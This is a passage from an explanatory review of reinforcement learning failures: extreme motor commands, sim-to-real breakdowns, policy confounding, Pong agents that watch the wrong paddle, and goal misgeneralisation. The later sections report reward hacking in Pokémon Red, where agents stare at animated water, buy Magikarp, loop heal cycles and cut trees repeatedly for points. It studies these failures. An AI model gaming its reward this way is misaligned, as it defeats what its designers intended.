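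The coin-toss agents generally performed as well as the Gaussian ones, but they did worse on tasks that penalized effort. In one pole-balancing task, for example, they could hold the pole up but had to keep taking penalties for using large forces. They also had trouble with a few combinations of task and algorithm, such as SAC on the pole tasks.

Seyde and colleagues found that the Gaussian policies trained with one of the algorithms, MPO, also relied heavily on extreme commands, particularly in the walker, four-legged and finger-spinning tasks. On the pole task with a penalty for effort, the Gaussian agent used extreme forces to swing the pole up and then forces near zero to balance it.

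Large forces also make an agent explore more widely, so the coin-toss agents might have made up for crude control by finding good strategies sooner. To check this, Seyde and colleagues trained new agents to imitate finished Gaussian policies, which removes most of the need to explore. The new coin-toss agents learned about as well as the new Gaussian agents on every task tested except the humanoid, so the intermediate commands of the policies they imitated mattered little in most tasks.

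These results show that extreme commands are good enough for many tasks, but not that the tasks require them. In the earlier example with c = 0.5, full force gives a reward of 0.30 and the best command gives 0.32. When the difference is this small, the reward has little influence on which force the agent chooses, and the form of the policy can determine the choice.

### How the action output favours the limits

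A Gaussian has no upper or lower limit, so the program has to fit the values drawn from it into the allowed range. One method is clipping, which replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. With a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and limits of −1 and 1, about 32% of commands end up exactly at a limit.

With clipping, a policy mean of 3 and a policy mean of 30 produce almost the same commands, so the reward does not push the mean back towards the allowed range. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) explains that clipping can also bias the learning signal towards actions sampled beyond the limits. A Beta distribution avoids both problems because it covers only the allowed range.

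Another method is to squash each draw u with the function tanh(u), which approaches −1 and 1 smoothly. This compresses large draws into narrow bands beside the limits. If the draws have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 14% of commands fall within 5% of the range's width from either limit. If the standard deviation is 2, about 46% do.

He and colleagues trained a muscle policy with clipping and tested the effects of its mean and its random noise separately. With the noise removed, 84% of commands were still near a limit. With the noise kept but the mean moved to the middle of the range, 78% were. Either the mean or the noise is enough to produce the habit, so turning off the noise after training would not remove it. Changing how the simulated muscles respond to commands made almost no difference.

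Replacing the Gaussian with a Beta distribution reduced the share of commands near a limit from 89% to 15%, and the average return was slightly higher. The body and the reward were the same, so the task did not require extreme commands.

The switch to a Beta distribution may also have changed the effect of the entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable actions. A Gaussian's entropy is log σ plus a constant, where σ is the standard deviation, so it doesn't depend on the mean. If the learner calculates the entropy before squashing the commands with tanh, it can always increase the bonus by widening the distribution, even if this only pushes more commands to the limits. Calculating the entropy after squashing adds the average of log(1 − tanh²u), where u is the command before squashing. This term is very negative near the limits, so it pulls the mean towards the middle of the range.

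He and colleagues tested this by changing only the entropy bonus in policies that used tanh. They trained each version three times with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), another standard algorithm, and repeated the experiment with separate code on a simulated dog that has to stand. The table gives the percentage of commands within 5% of a limit.

| Entropy bonus | Walking legs | Legs, noise removed | Standing dog | Dog, noise removed |
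|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Measured before squashing | 71 | 61 | 46 | 37 |
| None | 30 | 26 | 24 | 22 |
| Measured after squashing | 19 | 12 | 5 | 2 |

The order was the same in every training run, but the returns had no such consistent order. The legs had the highest return with no bonus, and the dog with the bonus measured after squashing.

The habit also depends on the learning method in ways that are harder to explain. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the share of motor commands above 95% of the limit for two methods without random noise. In a maze for a simulated humanoid, the share was 0.7% with the first method and 92.3% with the second. In the hardest maze for a four-legged "ant", it was higher with the first method, at 61%, than with the second, at 36%.

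Agents may also stay away from the limits because the designer has set those limits very far apart. In *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, Raffin (2025) describes a four-legged robot whose commands could range from −100 to 100, enough to request a joint movement of about 1,432 degrees. PPO starts with a standard deviation of about 1 regardless of the range, and after training more than 99.9% of its commands were between −5 and 5. SAC stretches its squashed distribution over the full range, so the robot made huge random movements and learned nothing. It learned to walk after Raffin cut the range to 3% of the original, reduced the early exploration and changed the network.

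### Why simulated success may not carry over

In simulation, Seyde and colleagues found that coin-toss and Gaussian policies were about equally robust to changes in the robot's body and to noisy or delayed sensors. They suggest that the body smooths out the commands, since a heavy limb cannot reverse direction as fast as a command can. Using more energy in simulation also has no downside if the reward doesn't penalize effort.

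On a real robot, rapid changes in force can waste energy, wear out the motors and set off vibrations that the simulator does not model (Ko, Goo and Hong, *DAMPER*, 2026). Sensor noise will also make the motors jerk if a small change in the input causes a large change in the command.

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm in simulation to reach a target and stay within 10 centimetres of it for one second. An ordinary PPO policy succeeded every time in simulation, but in only 8.3% of 36 attempts on a real Franka arm, where it swung back and forth too much to stay near the target. Two policies trained to move smoothly succeeded in 50% and 72% of attempts. The difference was smaller when the arm only had to put down a cube. The ordinary policy succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts and the smooth ones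 in 6 and 5, but this is too few attempts to rank them.

*Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a four-legged robot. Policies trained with and without an energy penalty performed about equally well in simulation. But on the real robot, the policy trained without the penalty made large jumps and failed to complete a 3.7-metre walk.

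These experiments are good evidence that jerky or forceful policies can fail on real robots. The evidence about wear is less direct, because Ahn et al. and Ko et al. mentioned it as a reason for smoothing but did not measure it.

### The price of gentler control

An effort cost penalises large commands, while a smoothness penalty usually penalises changes from one command to the next. A smoothness penalty of this kind doesn't discourage a controller from holding a motor at full force, and an effort cost does little to discourage small forces that alternate between forward and backward and make the motor shake.

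Seyde and colleagues found that both kinds of penalty made Gaussian policies less extreme. But they became only slightly more robust to disturbances, and the four-legged robot did worse on its original task.

An effort penalty can also stop an agent from learning the task at all. In versions of the tasks where reward was rare, Seyde and colleagues penalized effort by up to 0.5 per step. The Gaussian agents learned to save effort and never found the reward. The coin-toss agents received the same penalty for every action, so it could not discourage them from exploring, and they solved the tasks.

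The right size of penalty depends on the task. Peri and colleagues found that an energy penalty with a weight of 0.1 worked well when a simulated dog only had to walk, but made it crawl when it was supposed to run. It ran well with a weight of 0.01. To avoid choosing a weight, they calculated the network update that would save energy and removed the part that would affect the task reward. Across ten simulated tasks, this reduced energy use, measured as total torque, by 64% on average with similar returns. However, without further rewards for a natural gait, saving energy could produce new habits, such as walking on two legs and dragging the other two.

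Energy savings also occur on real robots. In *ECO* (2026), a small humanoid trained with a limit on its energy use walked about as fast as one trained with PPO, but the PPO-trained robot used about 2.3 times as much motor power.

Recent smoothing methods work well in simulation, but they sometimes lower the return. Many studies use a score from *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which is higher when the commands contain more rapid oscillation. Ko and colleagues' method lowered this score in all 12 combinations of task and algorithm they tried, but the average return fell in seven of them. For a one-legged hopper, the score fell from 3.06 to 0.24 and the return from 3,604 to 3,078. Their method removes the part of the smoothing update that conflicts with the task. When they left that part in, the hopper's score fell to 0.05 and its return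 to 317.

Ahn and colleagues had more success by increasing the penalty gradually. They add (k/K)λ‖μ(s′) − μ(s)‖² to the training loss, where μ(s) and μ(s′) are the policy's average commands in two successive situations, λ is the final weight, and k/K is the fraction of training completed. The agent can therefore learn the task before it has to move smoothly. Over five tasks and two algorithms, this reduced the oscillation score by 63% on average without lowering the average return in any of them. With SAC on the simulated ant, the return was 4,251, compared with 3,656 without smoothing and 2,572 with the full penalty from the start.

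Difficult movements still require a compromise between success and smoothness. *Athena-WBC* (2026) describes an 80-kilogram humanoid that learns to copy recorded human motion. Removing the effort and smoothness penalties from its reward raised its success rate on a set of hard movements from 91.8% to 95.3%, but also raised the average squared change between commands from 0.54 to 1.46. The developers considered this too jerky for a real robot. Their final policy, which also had specialist teachers and further training, succeeded 94.9% of the time with an average squared change of 1.03.

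## Why do agents keep habits that work only on their usual paths?

An agent can have narrow experience even in a varied environment, because it mostly stops trying other paths once it has found a good one. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that the agent may then stop using information that it needs everywhere except on that path. The paper calls the cause policy confounding.

They give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It normally reaches the coffee machine by a corridor, so it enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and returns with a copy. Unlike the blind agent trained in a single house, which failed in buildings it had never seen, this robot fails on a route that was open to it throughout training.

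### A signal shown only once

Their main experiment uses a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent starts at the left, and a green goal and a purple goal are at the right. At the start, a green or purple signal shows which goal is correct. The agent earns 1 for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 at every step. It always senses its location but sees the signal only at the start. Its input includes its last ten observations, so it can remember the signal.

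One of the best policies is to go up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follow the upper or lower lane to the goal. An agent that always does this can forget the signal after its first move, because its location reveals what the signal was. Other routes are equally short and earn the same reward, but an agent whose green and purple routes overlapped would have to remember the signal for longer.

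Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in this maze and regularly tested them in a copy with a patch of ice in the middle, which pushes an agent from one lane into the other. An agent could also have changed lanes in the original maze, so the ice only forces it onto a path it had stopped taking. Averaged over ten training runs, the return at first rose in both mazes. As the agents settled on fixed paths, it fell in the icy maze but stayed high in the original. An agent that relies on its location alone chooses the wrong goal whenever the ice has moved it to the other lane, so in the icy maze it does worse than an agent that picks a goal at random.

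To check that the agents had stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues gave the network each observation twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, they barely changed. After 10,000 steps, the signal strongly affected them at the far end of the upper lane. Its effect there had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while its effect on the first move had grown. The agents had therefore learned to use the signal at the end of the maze and later lost this ability.

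### What the agent needs to know

The theory behind this compares two standards for what an agent may safely ignore. Let s be the agent's state, which here means everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. A representation Φ(s) keeps some of this information and drops the rest. A representation is Markov if it meets two conditions for every state s and every action a:

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

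Pr(Φ(s′) | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

Here R is the reward and s′ is the next state. The information in Φ predicts the next reward and the next value of Φ as accurately as the full state does. Such a representation is sufficient everywhere in the environment.

The weaker standard applies to one policy, π. A representation is π-Markov if the same two conditions hold in the states that π visits, for the actions that π takes there. They can fail in every other state.

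Because the weaker standard covers fewer states, an agent never needs more information to meet it than to meet the stronger one, and sometimes needs less. An agent that never moves needs no information to predict what will happen next. In the T-maze, the smallest Markov representation is the initial signal and the current location, but under the policy with separate lanes, location alone is enough from the first move onwards.

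Location can replace the signal only because of how the agent behaves. If the agent moved at random, its location would be unrelated to the signal. Under the best policy, the signal determines the first move and the first move determines every later location, so location and signal are perfectly correlated. The correlation therefore gets stronger as the agent gets better at the task.

Suau and colleagues express the difference with the do-operator, a piece of notation from the study of cause and effect. Under the best policy, arriving at the green goal always earns 1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. The expression do(L = green goal) means setting the agent's location L to the green goal regardless of how it would normally get there. The reward is then 1 or −1, depending on the signal. A policy confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

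R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch occurs in the prediction of the next state.

If a π-Markov representation contains only part of the information in a minimal Markov one, the policy must be confounding it. The proof is by contradiction. Without confounding, the smaller representation's predictions would hold in every state, not only in those that π visits. It would then be Markov, which is impossible because nothing can be left out of a minimal Markov representation.

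The substitute can even be irrelevant to the task. If an agent always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, its position always matches the time on a clock, so it can choose its actions by the clock and ignore its surroundings. Suau and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents relied on game timers and background clouds, and others in which agents scored highly in Atari games by repeating memorised sequences of actions.

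### Broadening the agent's experience

A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so it can forget what it learned about places it no longer visits. A learner that uses a table avoids this because each state has its own entry, and practice in one place doesn't change the entries for others. PPO makes forgetting more likely because it is an on-policy method, meaning it learns only from what the current policy has just done. Once the agent has settled on two paths, its training data contain nothing that would penalise it for ignoring the signal.

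Suau and colleagues compared PPO with DQN (deep Q-network) on the T-maze and two other small grids, Key2Door and Diversion. DQN is an off-policy method that learns from random samples of past experiences stored in a replay buffer. In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. Its current observation does not show whether it has the key, but in training it always starts near the key, so it can infer that it has the key when it is near the door. In the test, it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent's input is seven bits for its column and one for its row. The best path stays in the top row, so the agent can ignore the last bit until a diversion sign in the test forces it into the bottom row. The agent observes the full state in Diversion, so the problem does not depend on memory.

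PPO failed the altered versions of all three tasks. DQN with a buffer of 100,000 experiences performed optimally in both versions of each task, and still did so long after its policy had settled. With a buffer of 10,000, its performance in the icy maze declined because recent, very similar paths had replaced the early, more varied ones in the buffer.

Random actions also helped. DQN normally took no random actions after the first 20,000 steps. When Suau and colleagues kept 10% of actions random, the agent with the small buffer could still cope with the ice. They also replaced 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones. This prevented the decline in the T-maze and improved results in Diversion, but did not solve Key2Door.

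Noise may fail in the corridor because it rarely brings the agent to the door without the key. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) estimates that, in a later version of the corridor, an agent that ignores the key but takes the best action 90% of the time would have the key on about 99.9% of its visits to the last square before the door. The corridor has only two actions, left and right, so replacing 20% of a perfect agent's actions with random ones has the same effect. The agent would then lack the key on only about one visit in a thousand, too few to teach it much. More noise would make these visits more common, but too much changes which path is best, and random actions can be dangerous outside a simulator.

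### Comparing an action with the average

Suau argues that a standard part of many learning methods also counteracts policy confounding. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, make an action more likely according to how well it turns out. The simplest measure of this is Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. Most methods use the advantage instead:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

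V(s) is the average return from s under the current policy, so the advantage measures how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. Researchers usually subtract V because it makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

Suppose the network has come to ignore the key and represents only its location. Its estimate of V is then an average over visits with and without the key, weighted by how often each occurs. Suau proves that in such a case

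A(s, a) = (1 − P) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

where P is the probability of being in state s and taking action a, given what the network represents, and Q̃ is the average return of all the other combinations of state and action that look the same to it. The more common a combination is, the smaller its advantage becomes.

In Suau's version of Key2Door, opening the door earns a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it, and each step subtracts 0.01. The agent's input shows whether it has the key. The table gives the value of going right from the last square for policies that differ in how often they take the best action.

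| Best action taken | Visits with key | Q with key | Advantage with key | Q without key | Advantage without key |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

An agent that learns from Q gets a push of 1 towards going right every time it does so with the key. When it goes right without the key, it gets no push in either direction. Going left without the key gets a push of up to 0.76 for these policies, but an agent with a good policy seldom reaches that choice without the key. The agent can therefore form a habit of going right whether or not it has the key. An agent that learns from the advantage gets hardly any push from its routine successes, but it gets a strong push away from going right on the rare occasions when it does so without the key.

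Suau tested this in the same three grids, with PPO and with a simpler method called REINFORCE, training each version ten times. Agents that learned from the advantage did well in both the original and altered grids, while those that learned from Q did well only in the originals. Larger training batches, which are more likely to include rare situations, improved the Q agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-maze.

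The PPO agents in the earlier study had used advantages and still failed. Suau attributes this to a common step in PPO programs, which rescales the advantages in each batch to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a batch contains only visits to the last square with the key, under the policy that takes the best action 90% of the time. Going right has an advantage of 0.006, and going left has an advantage of −0.044. Rescaling raises the advantage of going right to about 0.33, so the routine successes regain much of their influence. In the altered version of Key2Door, PPO did poorly with rescaling and well without it.

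The reweighting may not be the whole explanation. In the T-maze, agents that learned from Q came to always take the upper lane for green and the lower lane for purple, while those that learned from the advantage kept varying their routes. Varied routes weaken the correlation between location and signal even without the reweighting, so the advantage may help mainly by keeping agents from settling on one route. All three grids were built to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about larger tasks. The theorem assumes that the program estimates Q at least partly from actual returns. If a network also estimated Q, that estimate could ignore the key too.

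### Simple policies come first

A policy that ignores the signal is simpler than one that uses it, and simplicity itself may affect what an agent learns. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) developed a theory in which learning trades off performance against simplicity, and tested its predictions on a small network.

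The theory describes an idealised learner. Ordinary training adjusts a single set of network weights, but this learner assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, w, and revises these probabilities as it sees more episodes. After n episodes, the probability of w is proportional to

φ(w) × exp(−n Gₙ(w))

where φ(w) is the probability before training and Gₙ(w) is the estimated regret, or how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible. Each additional episode therefore makes the learner less tolerant of regret.

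A policy also gains probability if many different sets of weights produce nearly the same regret as it does. Elliott and colleagues measure this with the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how quickly the volume of such weights shrinks as the permitted difference in regret gets smaller. A simple policy has a low λ. For large n, the learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

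n Gₙ + λ log n

The regret term grows faster than the complexity term, so the policy with less regret eventually becomes more probable. Until then, a simpler policy can be more probable despite performing worse. If the simpler policy's regret is higher by δG and its complexity lower by δλ, the switch happens after n episodes, where n / log n = δλ / δG. With δλ = 100 and δG = 0.1, this takes about 9,100 episodes. With δG = 0.01, it takes about 117,000. A fault that appears only in rare situations adds little to the average regret, so a simple policy with such a fault can remain more probable for a long time.

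Elliott and colleagues tested whether ordinary training also moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. Their agent sees a whole grid of 11 by 11 open squares and moves a mouse through it to reach cheese. It earns 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted by the time taken, and nothing otherwise. In the main setting, the cheese is in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest. The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

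Training typically had three stages, with long periods of little change between fairly sudden improvements. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed for the top left corner, but took the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it took a shortest path to the cheese. The second-stage policy finds the cheese in all corner episodes and in 29% of the others, or 57.5% overall. It fails whenever the cheese is below the mouse or to its right.

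Over 25 training runs, the estimated λ averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, and regret fell each time λ rose. The theory predicts both changes. But Elliott and colleagues chose this setting because it most often produced all three stages, so the runs do not show how common the sequence is. In some settings that put less weight on arriving quickly, the agents went straight from the first stage to the third. Agents trained with the cheese always in the corner learn to go there even when the cheese is elsewhere, which is a case of goal misgeneralisation.

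The theory does not fully explain these results, because Elliott and colleagues have not established how the idealised learner relates to ordinary training. The main theorem also relies on a condition that holds when actions have predictable results but may fail when those results depend partly on chance. In all of their runs, λ gradually fell during the last stage although the policy hardly changed, which suggests the network kept finding simpler ways to produce the same behaviour. A similar drift could explain why the T-maze agents lost the signal after learning to use it, but the study did not test this.

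### Following the wrong paddle

Agents can also rely on a correlation that their own behaviour did not create. In the Atari game *Pong*, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a slight delay, so an agent can place its own paddle by watching the opponent's.

Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, suspected that this was happening in a version of *Pong* they had built. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball often won with 21 points. They played no better than chance against people, or against an opponent that moved at random while the ball was travelling away from it. An agent trained with a larger ball, which is easier to see, learned to compete against people too.

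In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose decisions a person can read as a series of comparisons between objects. Their *Pong* agent compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 0.99, and the ball flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

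They then hid the opponent, which carried on playing as before. The scores of these agents, and of ordinary agents that learn from the screen image, dropped to the level of random play. Maps of which parts of the image influence a decision are a common way to inspect such networks, but they had not revealed this weakness. They had marked the ball and both paddles as important. A similar method had earlier suggested a different shortcut. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), an agent that beat the computer opponent over 95% of the time seemed to attend to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached, which the study attributed to the game's predictability.

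Delfosse and colleagues trained new agents with the opponent removed from their inputs, and these agents could play whether or not the opponent was visible. Random actions, which helped in the T-maze, would be less promising here. The opponent follows the ball whatever the agent does, so the correlation holds on unusual paths too.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) extended these tests to 17 Atari games, mostly by simplifying the games or changing details such as colours. The agents had trained only on the original games. In the simplified *Pong*, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, which should make it easier to beat. But the position of its paddle then no longer indicates where the ball is when the agent has to return it. The table gives typical scores over 30 games, calculated as the agent's points minus the opponent's.

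| Learning method | Original *Pong* | Opponent stops after each return |
|---|---:|---:|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. The IMPALA agent was one of the weaker players in the original game but lost only 3 points, so agents that learn from the screen image do not always rely completely on the opponent's paddle.

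Which agent coped best depended on how the game was changed. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one change made all the cars stand still. The PPO agent's score fell from 31 to about 8, while the IMPALA agent's rose from 33 to 35. When the cars stood still at the edge instead, the PPO agent scored 39 and the IMPALA agent 11. Agents given information about objects instead of raw images coped better with changes of colour, but many still failed when a change affected how the game worked.

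## Is a habit the fault of the reward or of the learner?

The *Pong* agents learned to watch the wrong paddle although their reward correctly counted only points won and lost. Other agents have odd habits because the reward as written reinforces them. One way to tell these cases apart is to compare the reward the habit earns with what the intended behaviour would earn in the training situations. If the habit earns more, the fault lies in the reward or in a rule of the environment. If both earn the same, the reward favours neither. If the habit earns less, the agent has failed to learn something better, perhaps because it lacked information or memory.

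### Paid to watch the water

In *Pokémon Red*, the player collects creatures called Pokémon, raises their levels by fighting, and must beat eight "gym leaders" and a final champion. This takes a person about 25 hours. The game is too long for an agent to finish by trial and error, so developers reward smaller achievements along the way. Agents have repeatedly found ways to collect these rewards without getting any further in the game.

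Peter Whidden, a software engineer, trained an agent to play Pokemon Red, and a 2023 video made its failures famous. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, he first rewarded the agent whenever the screen looked noticeably different from earlier ones. He meant this to encourage exploration, but the agent could also earn the reward by standing still in front of animated water. The second version of the program, which Whidden published as PWhiddy in *PokemonRedExperiments*, rewards new map coordinates instead of new screens. Standing still earns nothing under this rule, though the water may not have been the reason for the change.

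The reward for new screens also gave the agent no reason to fight, so it ran from every battle. Whidden then added a reward based on the total level of the party, the Pokémon the player carries. The agent began to fight and to catch Pokémon, but it developed two new habits.

One habit was buying Magikarp, a nearly useless fish that a salesman offers at a high price. A purchase adds five levels to the party at once, which is much quicker than earning them in battle. The agent bought more than 10,000 Magikarp.

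Pleines and colleagues, who trained agents on the first fifth of the game, used a formula that makes extra levels less valuable once the party is strong enough. If L is the party's total level, the reward is

R = 0.5 × min(L, (L − 22)/4 + 22)

Each level adds 0.5 to the reward until the party's levels total 22, and 0.125 after that. A purchase that brings five levels would therefore add 2.5 for a weak party, more than the 2 points for winning an important battle, but only 0.625 for a strong one. When Pleines and colleagues removed the level reward, the agents completed an average of 4.6 of seven milestones instead of 4.2, but with five training runs that difference could be due to chance. The agents also ran away from wild Pokémon more often and carried an average of 1.6 Pokémon instead of 3.5, which became a handicap later.

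The other new habit was avoiding Pokémon Centers, where the player can heal the party for free. Each Center also has a computer for storing Pokémon. Whidden's agent once pressed the right buttons to deposit some of its party, and the total level dropped sharply. It then stayed away from the Centers until Whidden changed the reward again. HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours* recounts that he said a single loss was enough to cause the avoidance. Rewarding the agent only for exceeding its highest total so far would prevent the problem, because a deposit cannot lower a past record.

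It is less clear that the reward alone caused this habit. The agent lost reward for the deposit, not for the visit, so it could have gone in, healed its party and left the computer alone. But an agent in training presses some buttons at random, so each visit risked another deposit, and staying away may have been sensible.

### Paid to be healed

Pleines and colleagues rewarded healing directly, to encourage agents to look after their parties. Whenever the party gains health, the agent receives

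R = 2.5 × Σ (health after − health before) / maximum health

where the sum runs over the party's Pokémon. Losing health costs nothing. A Pokémon that loses half its health and regains it therefore earns 1.25 points, and can do so again and again.

Agents that started the game with Bulbasaur, a plant-like Pokémon, exploited the healing reward most. Bulbasaur has a move that heals it by draining its opponent's health. In a cave called Mt. Moon, the agents fought Zubats, bats that can do the same, so the battles went on almost endlessly. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agents took it to a Pokémon Center and collected another healing reward. The table compares agents trained with and without this reward for each of the three starting Pokémon. Cerulean City lies beyond the cave.

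| Starting Pokémon | Healing reward | Heals per episode | Center visits per episode | Reached Cerulean City |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Squirtle | Yes | 12.8 | 19.1 | 85% |
| Squirtle | No | 1.5 | 0.04 | 91% |
| Charmander | Yes | 25.9 | 57.8 | 53% |
| Charmander | No | 2.7 | 0.01 | 88% |
| Bulbasaur | Yes | 399.3 | 88.2 | 0% |
| Bulbasaur | No | 8.7 | 0.01 | 26% |

Removing the reward stopped the endless battles, but the agents also no longer used the Centers for their proper purpose. When the whole party faints, the game resumes at a Center the player has visited, so these agents had to walk back from the start of the game each time. With Squirtle, the share of episodes in which they beat the second gym leader fell from 27% to 7%, though results varied widely between runs.

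A less drastic remedy would be to subtract as much reward for lost health as the agent gets for healing, so that a cycle of damage and healing adds up to zero before discounting. The blind agents' reward for progress worked this way. In *Pokémon Red*, however, this would penalize the agent for every injury in a useful battle.

The discount factor can also produce a habit, even if every term in the reward is sensible. When Pleines and colleagues let agents choose their first Pokémon, the agents consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against the first gym leader, Brock. Squirtle takes one more button press to reach than Charmander, and Bulbasaur takes two more. The discount factor was 0.997 and beating Brock took more than 3,000 steps, so when the agent chooses, a reward for beating Brock counts for at most 0.997³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00012, of its value. The 2 points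 for that victory add about 0.0002 to the return, whereas a one-step delay in collecting the 2 points for choosing a Pokémon reduces the return by 0.006. On these figures, Charmander is the better choice for the discounted return that the agents trained on. A discount factor of 0.9995 would raise the weight of the victory to about 22%. Pleines and colleagues included that value in their search for the best setting but settled on 0.997.

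### Habits that show up on a map

An agent's return can't reveal a habit of this kind, because the return rises as the agent gets better at exploiting the reward. Even a measure of real progress can fail to reveal one. For example, the agents that started with Bulbasaur beat Brock in 95% of episodes, close to the 99% for agents that started with Squirtle, and got stuck only afterwards.

David Rubinstein, a co-author of the study by Pleines and colleagues, also worked with a team that set out to train agents on the whole game. The team ran 288 agents at once, too many to watch on video. *Metrics and Visualization*, part of the project's write-up, describes a map of the game world that colours each square by how many agents have been there, from blue for few to red for many.

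The map showed an agent looping around and cutting down trees. Small trees block some paths in the game, and the player can remove them with a move called Cut. The team had rewarded the use of Cut because agents need it to progress, but had given the reward the wrong weight. Agents then settled on whichever route let them cut the most trees.

A second feature of the training probably helped to sustain the loop. *The Environment*, another part of the write-up, explains that an episode lasted for the whole game, so the program periodically cleared its records of the places the agent had visited and the trees it had cut, without resetting the game. Trees the agent had already cut could presumably then earn a reward again.

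The maps also showed agents gambling to collect a reward for finding hidden objects, and avoiding battles because fighting took time away from exploring. In one case, the map revealed the fastest route through a dark tunnel. An efficient route and an exploit both appear on a map as a path that many agents follow, so a person still has to judge which one it is.

### Penalties for loops and repeated buttons

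Another approach is to penalise the habit itself. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) trained agents on three early tasks in the same game: leaving the house, reaching tall grass, and winning the first battle against a rival. Their early agents paced between two squares or pressed the same button repeatedly. In the published reward, each move earns 0.2 times the distance covered, even on familiar ground. Without penalties, a hundred steps of pacing would earn 20 points, the same as the reward for reaching the tall grass.

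Mudireddy and Patibandla subtracted a small amount from the reward when the agent had visited a square more than three times, and more after five visits. They also penalised repeating patterns among the last 20 actions and repeated returns to the same small area. They counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one square more than ten times or the program detected repeating patterns more than 20 times. In samples of 1,000 episodes, the share counted as loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%.

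This comparison measures much the same behaviour that the penalties target, so we would expect an improvement. It doesn't show that the agents made better progress. The trained agents left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in 60% and won the battle in about 50%, but Mudireddy and Patibandla give no matching figures for agents without the penalties.

The reward drops by 0.1 after three presses of the same button in a row and by another 0.2 beyond five. The two buttons that open menus were also removed. Movement rose from 27.2% of actions to 68.2%, while doing nothing fell from 28.4% to 7.5%. Removing the buttons can't directly account for much of the increase in movement. Before the change, all buttons other than movement and the A button made up only 12.3% of actions, and sharing these out among the remaining actions would have raised movement to about 31%. But agents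 that never get lost in a menu may learn to move sooner, so the effect of the penalties is uncertain.

Harsh penalties made training collapse, so Mudireddy and Patibandla reduced them about tenfold. They also found one habit that the reward did not cause. In *Pokémon Red*, the first press of a direction button only turns the character, and the second moves it. Their program had treated one press as one step, so the agents spun on the spot. Sending two presses for every movement stopped the spinning.

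### The right reward and the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct in every situation the agent meets, but several goals would earn it equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. The levels varied between episodes, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

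Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents in levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which had always earned as much as going to the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to ignore it. Ignoring the coin would have lost an agent at most 2% of its return in training, so even a small loss was enough to change what the agents learned. Some agents pick up the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even agents trained without any randomly placed coins collected the coin slightly more often than that, so they may not have ignored it completely.

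In a second experiment, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Agents trained with the cheese in varying positions near the corner still relied on location unless the area it moved within was quite large.

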